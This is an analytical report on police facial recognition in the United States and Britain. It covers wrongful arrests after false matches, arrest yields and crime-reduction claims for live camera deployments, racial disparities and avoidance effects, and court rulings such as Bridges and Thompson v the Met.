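In 1993 the psychologist Gary Wells showed how readily witnesses pick a lookalike when the culprit is not in the line-up. People watched a staged theft and then looked at a line-up. When the thief was in it, 54% picked him and 21% picked nobody. When other witnesses saw the same line-up without the thief, only 32% picked nobody. The share who picked one particular innocent man rose from 13% to 38%, because many witnesses who would have chosen the thief chose that man instead.

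Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States in which police followed a facial recognition result with a line-up and the witness picked the wrong person. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation of the match was an officer's comparison of the two photographs.

### Detroit's arrests and its new rules

In October 2018 a man stole about $3,800 worth of watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police searched for his face using a still from the shop's camera, and the software ranked an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams ninth among the possible matches. Detroit police put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had not been in the shop and had seen only the video, so her choice was based on the same footage as the software's search.

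Officers arrested Williams, who is Black, on his front lawn in January 2020 while his wife and young daughters watched, and held him for about 30 hours. Police had not asked where he was during the theft. A video he posted at the time showed him driving home from work.

Porcha Woodruff's case had a better witness, because the victim had spent time with the woman involved before he was robbed and carjacked in January 2023. Detroit police ran the woman's face from petrol station video through facial recognition software, which returned Woodruff's 2015 police photograph. The victim then picked Woodruff from six pictures. Officers arrested Woodruff, who is also Black, in February and held her for about 11 hours, although she was eight months pregnant and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case within a month.

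Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work. He was right that a detective could have prevented the arrest by asking whether the carjacker was pregnant. But the software also contributed, because it led police to show the victim Woodruff's picture.

Robert Williams sued with the ACLU's help, and Detroit settled in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result, or only on that result and a line-up that followed from it. They must have independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold a line-up. The department also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

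Many police departments already had a rule that a match was only a lead, but officers could formally satisfy it by adding a line-up. Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit against the detective can go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Under Detroit's stricter rule, a line-up that follows from a match does not count as confirmation. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has written a similar protection into state law.

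Detroit police's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The ACLU lists three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since. That is encouraging, but three cases in four years are too few to show that the rules worked. The fall in searches also doesn't show how many crimes went unsolved as a result.

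### Stops and arrests in Britain

Live facial recognition gives officers less time to check a match, but the person is there to object. In February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. The system matched him to an image of his brother, and officers stopped him. Thompson says that he offered several identity documents, but that officers kept him for 20 to 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. He later challenged the Met's policy in the High Court.

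Brothers often look alike, so the officers had some reason to think the alert was right. But Thompson's documents were better evidence than his face, because a resemblance to his brother would not explain a bank card in his own name. The encounter shows that an innocent person can lose time and dignity because of a false alert, even without being arrested. According to the BBC, none of the ten false alerts the Met recorded in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest.

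Arrests can still follow, and the mistake may sometimes be in the watchlist rather than the match. Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (2026) describes a roofer whom police wrongly arrested at a live deployment, held for 24 hours and took to court before he could clear his name. The group asked police to reveal how many innocent people they had put on watchlists. If he was on the watchlist by mistake, the software may have recognised his face correctly.

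Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 after a retrospective facial recognition search. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. The software matched CCTV of the burglar with Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage who lived 100 miles away in Southampton and had never visited Milton Keynes. Police handcuffed him at his parents' home, where he was working, and held him for almost ten hours.

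Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. His solicitor, Gould, adds in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026) that he had no convictions. Officers could have checked where he lived and worked before arresting him, without relying on his face.

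Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said that its officers had relied on their own visual assessment after the match, and that racial profiling played no part. Experiments by Howard and by Fysh and Bindemann give reason to doubt that this assessment was independent of the match. An officer told Choudhury that the arrest might have resulted from bias in the technology, but saw no need to raise the case for wider learning in the force because senior officers were already reviewing facial recognition.

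We cannot tell from one arrest whether the algorithm's higher error rate for Asian faces caused the match. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* reports that Choudhury is suing for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. In early 2026 South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match and held for 13 hours.

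Choudhury's photograph was in the national database because police had wrongly arrested him before. In 2021, when he was a student, someone attacked him on a night out, and police arrested him and released him without further action. They kept the picture, and took another after the second wrongful arrest. He now fears that a burglary anywhere in Britain could bring officers to his door, and says that having to declare his arrests makes it harder to get security clearance for government work.

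### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

Yu and Wessler's 2026 list for the ACLU names 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. Osorio is not on it, so the known total is at least 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a total of at least nine as of March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth, although the ACLU's list of 14 already includes him. The counts may differ because their compilers disagree about how large a part the software must have played for a case to be included.

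Press reports identify at least eight of the 14 people on the ACLU's list as Black, including Robert Williams and Woodruff, whereas Black people make up about 14% of the American population. Nearly all of the first seven cases Wessler counted involved Black people. The later additions are more mixed and include Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, who are white. Even with these additions, the list includes far more Black people than one would expect if false matches led to arrests equally often in every group.

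The cause could be the software's errors, the number of Black people in police databases, which suspects officers search for, or how carefully they check the results. Publicity may also play a part, since campaigners and journalists concerned about racial bias were more likely to find cases that fitted that concern.

The list cannot show how often facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests. A case becomes known only if the person learns that police used the software, shows that police had the wrong person, and finds a lawyer or journalist. The AI Incident Database, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that police did not always tell defendants about the software. Somebody who pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail might never find out. The ACLU did not add Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest to its count until 2026.

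Calculating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of arrests that followed a facial recognition search, and the United States has no national figure. Fifteen cases could be a few errors among a very large number of correct arrests or a small sample of many more wrongful ones. They are better evidence of how mistakes happen than of how often. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, officers did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

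### What British inspectors found

The police inspectorate's November 2026 report on retrospective searches, which covered police forces and the National Crime Agency, found that some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence to follow up, not evidence that a person committed the crime. CaraComp quotes the inspectors as finding that officers sometimes placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough further checks.

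These findings matter more than the individual cases because inspectors looked at how forces routinely work, whereas cases become public only when something has gone badly wrong. They also weaken the usual official reassurance that trained people check every result, since a well-trained operator may still pass a name to an investigator who does not know how much more evidence is needed. The summary does not show how often this happened, so it is unclear whether inadequate checking was common or confined to a few forces.

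Wilding and Booth report that in December 2024 William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, voiced concern that police were keeping and using pictures of people they had arrested but never charged. Inspectors later found that forces had kept custody images too long.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had found similar weaknesses in August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that forces met the expected standards in some areas but were inconsistent overall. The regulator asked for clearer senior oversight, better training, and fuller records of where images came from and who received them.

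Some forces did not always record their searches either, according to CaraComp's summary of the inspection. Without a record, someone wrongly arrested may be unable to find out that a search led police to them, and nobody can check whether the officer who approved the match had approved other wrong ones. Britain has a rough count of the searches its police run, but the missing records leave it without a reliable count of wrongful arrests.

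## What do live deployments achieve, and for whom?

Live deployments find people the police are looking for, usually with one arrest for every few thousand faces scanned. It is much less clear whether they reduce crime, because police have mostly compared an area's crime figures before and after the cameras arrived, without also checking similar areas that had no cameras. Evidence on who benefits is weaker still. Forces publish arrest numbers but apparently not the ethnicity of victims, so it is hard to tell whether the cameras protect the communities they scan most.

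### Arrests per deployment and per face

Wilding and Booth report that the Home Office credits live cameras in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a total of over 1,400 arrests since the force began using the technology, and more than 1,000 of those people were later charged or cautioned.

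Arrest totals grow with the number of deployments, so the table compares rates. The London deployment and arrest figures come from Garbett. The number of faces comes from South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, although that article counts only 1,010 arrests. The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, and the Essex figures from Jennings and Biometric Update. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) repeats the results that Western Australia's police gave the Guardian for a five-month trial.

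| Place and period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per deployment | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2025 | 231 | 3.5 million | 1,130 | 4.9 | 3,100 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | 470,000 | 173 | 7.2 | 2,700 |
| Essex, before its pause | 76 | 2,586,230 | 120 | 1.6 | 21,600 |
| Essex, since April 2026 | 22 | 353,000 | 57 | 2.6 | 6,200 |
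| Western Australia, 2026 | 100 | 1,380,882 | 122 | 1.2 | 11,300 |

The first Essex row is doubtful. Jennings's total works out to 34,000 faces per deployment, about twice the average since April 2026. Essex Police's public page gives "more than 108,000" faces for the same 76 deployments, or about 1,400 each.

The arrests in the Australian row may not all have followed an alert. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) reports that police did not specify how many did. Of the 292 alerts, nine were wrong and 283 were correct. Police also reported speaking to 146 registered sex offenders and finding 10 people for welfare checks. Adding the 122 arrests gives 278, so most of the arrests could have come from alerts, but the groups may overlap.

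The number of matches and arrests depends heavily on who walks past the cameras. Three operations at the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, scanned 223,749 people and led to three arrests. Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in Norwich scanned over 7,000 people in November 2026 without a match. At London's rate of roughly one correct alert for every 1,600 faces, a crowd that size would have produced about four correct alerts.

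A force that wants more arrests per hour will therefore send its cameras to places where many people on the watchlist live or shop. The Met says it chose Croydon because the town centre was a crime hotspot and earlier deployments there had succeeded. Arrests made with the cameras lead the force to use them there again, whether or not anyone adds those arrests to the local crime rate, so this feedback loop is more direct than the one that runs through crime records. If past over-policing put more of Croydon's residents on the watchlist, it also made Croydon look like a productive site.

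The equality regulator puts the average yield at 0.06% of watchlist names, and Oswald and colleagues report a range from zero to 0.16%. The low rate suggests that the lists are poorly matched to the places where the cameras are used. It is not a sign of poor recognition, because most people on a list of 17,000 are nowhere near the camera on a given afternoon.

In 16 deployments that Essex Police reports for 2026, the cameras gave 145 correct alerts from lists averaging about 2,200 names, equal to 0.4% of the names listed. They gave one correct alert for every 1,900 faces scanned, not far behind the Met, whose lists are five to eight times as long. The comparison is rough because the two forces police different places. Although the extra names on the Met's lists add false alerts, the comparison suggests that most of them add few arrests.

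### Would police have found them anyway?

Arrest counts from live facial recognition include people whom officers would soon have found by knocking on doors. The cameras add only the arrests that would not have happened without them and the time saved on the others.

Suppose cameras lead to the arrest of 100 wanted people. If ordinary police work would have found half of those still free every three months, only about six would have been free a year later, so the cameras would have brought most arrests forward by a few months. If ordinary work would have taken five years to find half of them, about 87 would still have been free after a year. The force would report 100 arrests in both cases, although the cameras would have made much more difference in the second.

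Two of the Met's Croydon arrests show how much the gains can vary. One woman had been wanted since 2004 for failing to appear in court over an assault, so police had little prospect of finding her otherwise. Garbett points out that she was probably about 15 at the time of the offence. The other arrest was of a man wanted for a rape committed in Croydon during the pilot. Detectives were presumably already looking for him, so the cameras may have brought his arrest forward by only days or weeks, but that matters a great deal when a suspected rapist is free.

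A fair test would compare similar wanted people who were and were not on a watchlist. Police could not reasonably leave a rape suspect off the list for an experiment, but they could randomly choose which people wanted for minor offences to list, and measure how much sooner the listed people were caught than the rest.

The Met argues that live cameras replace slower and more intrusive ways of finding people. This is plausible, but the full cost of the deployments is unknown. Garbett reports that the force estimated its spending on software and hardware by 2023 at £500,000, and that it has declined to say how many officers attend deployments. London's mayor told her that the force does not collate specific costs. The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes in Croydon is based on the time the cameras were running, not on officers' hours. If 15 officers attended, each arrest would take almost nine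 hours of police time. Oswald and colleagues ask whether the same time and money would have achieved more elsewhere, which nobody can answer without figures for staffing and costs.

### The fall in crime in Croydon

From October 2025 the Met ran 15 cameras on street furniture at the two ends of Croydon's main shopping street, switching them on only for operations with officers present. Over six months, crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21% lower. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites both figures as evidence of the technology's benefits.

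A before-and-after comparison can establish that crime fell, but it cannot separate the cameras from everything else that changed. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a similar area without cameras:

effect of the cameras = change in Croydon − change in the comparison area

The Met gave no comparison area for Croydon's fall in crime. If crime in comparable town centres fell by 8% over the same period, for example, the cameras would account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall.

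Police also chose Croydon partly because its crime was high, so some decline might have followed anyway, as with the people officers added to the Gangs Matrix. The comparison is largely between temporary and fixed cameras, because police were already using facial recognition in the earlier year. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that the fixed cameras followed two years of temporary deployments in the town. By January 2026 the Met had counted 249 arrests from Croydon deployments since the start of 2024, well over half of them made before the fixed cameras were installed.

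Live facial recognition operations also brought officers onto the street. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests of extra policing in high-crime places, without facial recognition, and found notable reductions in crime in 62 of them. To isolate the effect of the cameras, a trial would have to compare camera operations with the same number of officers working without cameras.

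Chance could also explain part of the fall, especially for the rarer offences. The Met published percentages without the underlying counts. If offences against women and girls had fallen from 100 to 79, random variation alone would produce a change at least that large in either direction about one time in eight. If there had been 1,000 offences in total, a fall of 10.5% would be much harder to attribute to chance. HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK* reported the 12% fall after three months, so the fall had shrunk by the end of the pilot.

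The Spectator Australia argues in an opinion piece that the falls probably reflect deterrence, since people offend less when they expect to be caught. That principle is well supported, but live facial recognition does not detect crimes. A shoplifter who is not on a watchlist is no more likely to be recognised than before, though he may not know that. People on a watchlist have good reason to avoid the cameras and may offend elsewhere.

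The cameras' short running time also makes a large deterrent effect less likely. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 100 hours, or roughly 2% of the six months. To cut crime by a tenth over the whole period, the cameras would have needed an effect that lasted long after officers switched them off. That could happen if the arrests removed a few prolific thieves from the area. The Met says 61% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon, which fits this explanation, but it has not shown that those arrested were prolific or how long they stayed in custody.

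### Controlled studies

The most relevant British study is by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge, whose work in Essex in the first half of 2025 included the street test with actors. They also examined whether deployments affected crime. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against the technology, they found no noticeable impact on crime during or after a deployment. Essex Police, which commissioned the study, discusses only accuracy, not crime, in its public explanation of the results.

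Like the accuracy tests, this kind of study can miss a small effect. If a town centre normally has about 100 offences over the days being compared, the number will vary by about ten either way by chance, which would hide a 5% reduction. The finding makes a large local effect less likely, at least for van deployments in Essex, where arrests per deployment were far below Croydon's.

American evidence is more favourable but concerns a different use of the technology. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by Johnson and colleagues, covers 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. It compares changes in crime in cities that adopted facial recognition with changes in cities that had not yet done so. Adoption was followed by lower rates of serious violence and homicide, without wider racial gaps in arrests for violent crimes. The same team had earlier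 linked the technology to racial disparities in arrests.

Following cities over time is a better design than the earlier snapshot of a single year, but it can still mislead if departments changed tactics when they bought the technology. American police mostly run retrospective searches, which can identify unknown suspects, so the result can't be applied to live facial recognition vans on high streets.

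The British government could run a proper trial as part of its plan for more vans. If the Home Office sent them to forces in random order, researchers could compare areas that had received them with areas still waiting. Its published plans do not include such a trial. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) for the new legal framework proposes to measure success by the reactions of the public, police and other interested groups, and by data on how forces use the technology. The department would consider a review after at least three years.

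### Over-policed and under-protected

The strongest argument for cameras in heavily policed areas is that the people who live there also suffer more from crime. The American legal scholar Randall Kennedy argued in *Race, Crime, and the Law* (1997) that the criminal justice system harms Black Americans mainly by failing to protect them from crime, and less by excessive enforcement. On this view, keeping cameras out of a neighbourhood because police have mistreated its residents would harm them again by leaving them less protected from crime.

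British figures support the premise for the most serious crimes. Over the three years to March 2023, the homicide rate for Black people in England and Wales was about four times the rate for white people, according to the Office for National Statistics. The gap between Black and white people is much smaller for crime in general. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales for the year to March 2020, about 13% of white adults had been victims of a crime, as had a similar share of Black adults and about 20% of adults of mixed ethnicity.

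Cameras would therefore do most for Black Londoners if they led to arrests for serious violence. London's deputy mayor for policing has called the cameras a key part of the effort to reduce homicide. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests in the Met's 2024–25 figures involved violence against women and girls, including rape and domestic abuse. Those arrests are a substantial benefit to women if they would not otherwise have happened. But theft was the most common reason for arrest, and many theft victims are shops. Met officers also told Garbett in 2026 that their watchlists included no missing people.

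Under-protection often means that police failed to solve a crime or never heard about it. A live watchlist can't help in either case, because police must already have a name and a photograph for the suspect. It could help a victim whose attacker police have identified but not caught. Retrospective searches are more useful than live ones when the attacker is unknown, if somebody has a usable picture.

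More policing can both protect and burden the same community. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) studied 242 American cities and found that adding officers prevented homicides, with a per capita effect about twice as large for Black people as for white people. Larger forces also made more arrests for low-level offences, disproportionately of Black people. The study looked at officers, so its findings may not apply to cameras. It still shows why arrest totals are a poor measure of protection, since they count an arrest for a minor breach the same as one that prevents a stabbing.

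The Met already has records of the offence behind each arrest and usually knows who the victim was. It could use them to compare the ethnicity of victims, by offence, with the ethnicity of the people stopped. This would show whether the communities that benefit from the arrests also bear the burden of the stops.

### People who are scanned and not wanted

Police stop almost none of the people who pass the cameras. False alerts are rare. The Met says that of the ten people it wrongly flagged in 2024–25, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. Croydon's fixed cameras produced one false alert in six months.

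Correct alerts lead to far more stops than false ones. According to Garbett, police in London arrested 1,130 people after an alert in 2025 and stopped another 925 without taking further action. She presents the 925 as Londoners whose day police disrupted, and Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Many were probably on the list for another reason, such as a court order that officers wanted to check. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture in west London, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions, while the other 79 were apparently complying.

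Whether those 79 stops were harmful depends on what one thinks supervision involves. A court or the law had already restricted the people stopped, and random checks may encourage them to comply. But Garbett notes that courts imposed many of the orders before live facial recognition was common, when nobody expected a camera to identify the person on the way to the shops. Police do not have to record these stops, so the public cannot see the ethnic breakdown of the people stopped.

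Live facial recognition leads to more arrests per encounter than stop and search. Of the 2,055 people in Garbett's two groups, 55% were arrested, compared with 14.9% of people searched in England and Wales. If camera alerts replaced speculative searches, officers would stop fewer innocent people, and heavily searched groups would benefit most, but there is no evidence yet that this is happening. The comparison also makes the cameras look more effective than they are, because police already had grounds to look for most of the people they stopped after an alert.

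Officers' discretion is a safeguard only if they use it. According to Computer Weekly, the legal scholars Yeung and Li noted that evaluations of the early London trials had found a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers normally stopped anyone the system flagged.

### Staying away from places and protests

Live facial recognition may disadvantage some people who are never stopped, because they avoid places where they expect cameras. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, younger people and people from Asian, Black and mixed ethnic groups were much more likely than others to say they would stay away from events monitored by live facial recognition. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, before most Londoners had seen the cameras.

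Evidence of actual avoidance is better for other kinds of surveillance. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne used two large American surveys to study people whom police had stopped or arrested, or who had been to prison. They were less likely than similar people to deal with hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or community groups, which usually do not. This suggests that they were avoiding records rather than public life in general.

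If live cameras have the same effect, it will be strongest among people with past police contact, who are more common in over-policed groups. People who wrongly fear they are on a watchlist may avoid the town centre, just as people who are on one may.

Avoiding the cameras is easier in some places than others. Essex Police publishes most deployments several days ahead and says that avoiding the cameras is not in itself a reason to stop someone. Advance notice lets people who object keep away, but wanted people can also check the website and do the same. Garbett says that in London she has seen signs placed so close to stations and shopping centres that people were already in view of the cameras by the time they could read them.

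The best quantitative evidence on protest comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. They then used the weather to test the technology's effect, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. Chinese protesters face punishments that British ones do not, so the size of the effect would not carry over to London, but the study shows that facial recognition can suppress protest.

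The Met had not used live facial recognition at a protest by November 2025. Its commissioner told the London Assembly that he would be nervous about the chilling effect, but he did not rule it out for a violent protest that many wanted people were likely to attend. At Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, the force placed cameras on the approaches, not inside the event, and counted 61 arrests over the two days. There is no count of people who stayed at home because of the cameras, and estimating it would require attendance figures from comparable events without them.

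## What does the law require, and what have courts decided?

Britain has no statute written for police facial recognition, so its courts apply general human rights, equality and data protection law. South Wales Police lost the first case about live scanning in 2020, and the Met won the second in 2026 with a much more detailed policy. Neither judgment settles whether a force's choice of streets and watchlists discriminates against people it has over-policed. The European Union bans most live scanning by police, with exceptions that each member state may adopt or refuse. The American constitution sets few limits on it, and a claim based on unequal effects alone is almost impossible to win there.

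### Clarity, proportionality and discrimination

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it binding on British police. Live facial recognition interferes with this right as soon as the software makes a template of a passer-by's face, even if it deletes the template immediately. The interference is lawful only if it is proportionate and governed by clear rules.

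Under the clarity test, published rules must limit officers' choices well enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Those rules can be in a police policy. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court's judgment on the Met's policy, Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain the test through two stop and search cases. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a terrorism power that let officers search people on a hunch. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted a power to search for weapons because police needed evidence to use it, had to confine it to a defined area for a limited time, and had to record their reasons.

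Clear rules also offer some protection against discrimination. The court in *Gillan* noted that police had used the terrorism power disproportionately on Black and Asian people, and said that such wide discretion created a real risk of discrimination.

To decide whether a measure is proportionate, judges ask whether its aim is important enough, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether it strikes a fair balance between the interests of the people affected and those of the public. Even a clear policy can fail this test. For example, a rule that police must scan everyone in every street, every day, would leave officers no discretion but would almost certainly be disproportionate.

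In Britain, someone can claim discrimination under the Equality Act or under Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. A claim of indirect discrimination usually needs figures that compare groups, and police do not have such figures for the people they scan.

The Public Sector Equality Duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, obliges public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. A claimant can show a breach without proving that anyone suffered discrimination. Courts expect a body to consider these needs with an open mind before it decides, and to gather relevant information that it lacks. It can't hand the duty to a supplier. But a force that has properly considered an unequal effect may still go ahead,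 unless the effect amounts to unlawful discrimination.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, passed South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras while shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The system did not match him with anyone, and officers did not stop him. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used the cameras unlawfully.

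The force failed the clarity test because its rules left too much to individual officers. They allowed it to put suspects and people wanted on a warrant on a watchlist, which the court thought clear enough, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody. They also set no criteria for where the force could use the cameras. The court did not require a statute, because police already have a common law power to use photographs to prevent and detect crime, and it left the force to write better rules. The court called the immediate deletion of unmatched faces a crucial safeguard.

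Bridges lost his argument on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and held that the number of other people affected in the same way did not give it more weight. They described this as a matter of judgement, not multiplication.

That reasoning makes it hard to challenge live facial recognition on behalf of a whole neighbourhood. If the effect of each scan is treated as negligible, a district that police scan every week has little more ground for complaint than one they never scan. Someone whom police have stopped or put on a watchlist would have a stronger case, because the effect on that person is much greater than that of being scanned and having the data deleted.

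Bridges won on the equality duty without showing that the software was biased. South Wales Police had never checked, directly or through an independent test, whether the software's error rates differed by race or sex. The vendor kept details of its training data confidential. The court understood the commercial reasons but held that they did not relieve the force of its duty. The force also argued that officers reviewed every match before acting. The judges replied that people make mistakes in identification too, and that checking individual matches cannot show whether the system as a whole treats groups differently.

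The ruling gave forces a reason to commission independent tests. Oswald and colleagues point out that police now rely on Mansfield's laboratory evaluation to satisfy the duty. The ruling dealt only with bias in the software. The duty also applies when a force compiles a watchlist or chooses which high street to scan, but no British court appears to have ruled on whether a force met it in those choices.

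### The Met's three permitted uses

The Met adopted its current policy on 11 September 2024. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* credits the change to the lawsuit that its director Silkie Carlo and Shaun Thompson began that May. But the High Court judgment records that the Met had already decided in March to hold a review, three weeks after its officers wrongly stopped Thompson. The lawsuit may still have influenced the result, since the Met promised a "thorough and detailed" review after the lawsuit began.

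The policy permits live facial recognition for three purposes only.

| Permitted use | Where cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots for crime or missing people | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | For crime: suspects in the offence types approved for that hotspot, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders under special supervision. For missing people: everyone the Met is looking for as missing |
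| Security operations at important infrastructure or at public events under threat | Within about 300 metres, or near the closest transport access | Similar groups, plus people with terrorism convictions and people whom a court has barred from the area |
| Specific intelligence | Where the intelligence places a person | Serious suspects, people wanted by the courts, supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime |

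Big Brother Watch says the new policy removed broad categories such as victims and people at risk of harm. Officers may still add vulnerable people and victims of serious crime to watchlists when intelligence suggests where they are.

The Met requires a crime hotspot to be in the top quarter of its command area. To apply this rule, it divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, taking account of neighbouring hexagons. The harm score should limit the influence of minor drug offences, but the other two scores could still reflect them.

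A central group chaired by a deputy assistant commissioner considers bids to use the cameras at eligible sites. Each deployment then needs approval from an authorising officer, who first sees assessments of its effect on the community, equality and data protection.

Officers must also identify the main types of offence at a crime hotspot, and these types determine some of the names on the watchlist. The approved types include theft, drugs and immigration offences, and officers may choose among them based on crime data, intelligence or operational experience. Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders can go on any crime hotspot's list, even if they have no connection with the area.

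Under the policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, but there is a "general expectation" that officers will speak to the person once they have checked the match.

### Why the Met won

Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy let the Met put cameras almost anywhere busy. Holgate and Farbey disagreed in April 2026, holding that a broad power can still be clear as long as rules stop its use from depending on the will of individual officers. They found those rules in the combination of permitted uses, watchlist categories, permitted places, senior authorisation and a compulsory assessment of proportionality.

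The claimants relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who estimated that 47% of the Met's area could count as a crime hotspot, or 85% with access routes included. When he counted only roads and paths, the total was 62%. The Met replied that hotspots covered 25% of London and that cameras could physically go in less than a third of that, or 7.6% of the city. Part of the gap may come from the definition of a hotspot, since a place can qualify through either a high crime rate or a fast-rising one. If no place met both tests, half of each command area would qualify.

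The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. This follows from the clarity test, but it shows how little the test protects people in heavily policed areas. A precise rule that sent the cameras to the same three neighbourhoods every week would pass more easily than a vague rule that spread them evenly.

The dispute over "operational experience" raises the same difficulty. The claimants called the phrase subjective, but the judges read it as the Met's specialist, corporate knowledge of London, as opposed to an officer's hunch. That answers the concern that officers could act on a whim. However, if the force's collective experience comes partly from decades of searching some groups more than others, decisions based on it could be consistent and documented but still unequal. The claimants did not develop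 that argument.

### What the case left undecided

The claimants did not challenge proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty. They suggested that the policy could lead to more deployments in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges described the risk as "no more than faintly asserted". The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could lack the quality of law, but could not find that this one did on the thin arguments before them.

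Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity. He notes that authorising officers "should consider" whether a deployment will particularly affect one group, but doubts that this is enough to prevent a racially discriminatory choice of location. The lawyers may have left out proportionality because the Court of Appeal had already treated the effect of a scan as negligible, but that would not explain why they also left out the equality duty, on which Bridges had won.

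The Met's policy requires officers to treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects, which gives more weight to numbers than the Court of Appeal did. According to evidence from the equality regulator, the first 130 deployments under the policy scanned about 1.7 million faces, or roughly 13,000 each, against watchlists averaging 15,537 names. A future claimant could ask whether the Met had given those numbers the weight its policy requires.

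Nobody disputed the National Physical Laboratory's finding of no significant differences by race or sex, so the judges did not rule on whether the test was large enough to detect them. They also did not decide whether the Met had reused watchlists, whether long lists are effective, or whether officers follow the policy in practice. The Met had already settled the part of the claim about Thompson's stop and paid him an undisclosed sum, so no court has ruled on the stop.

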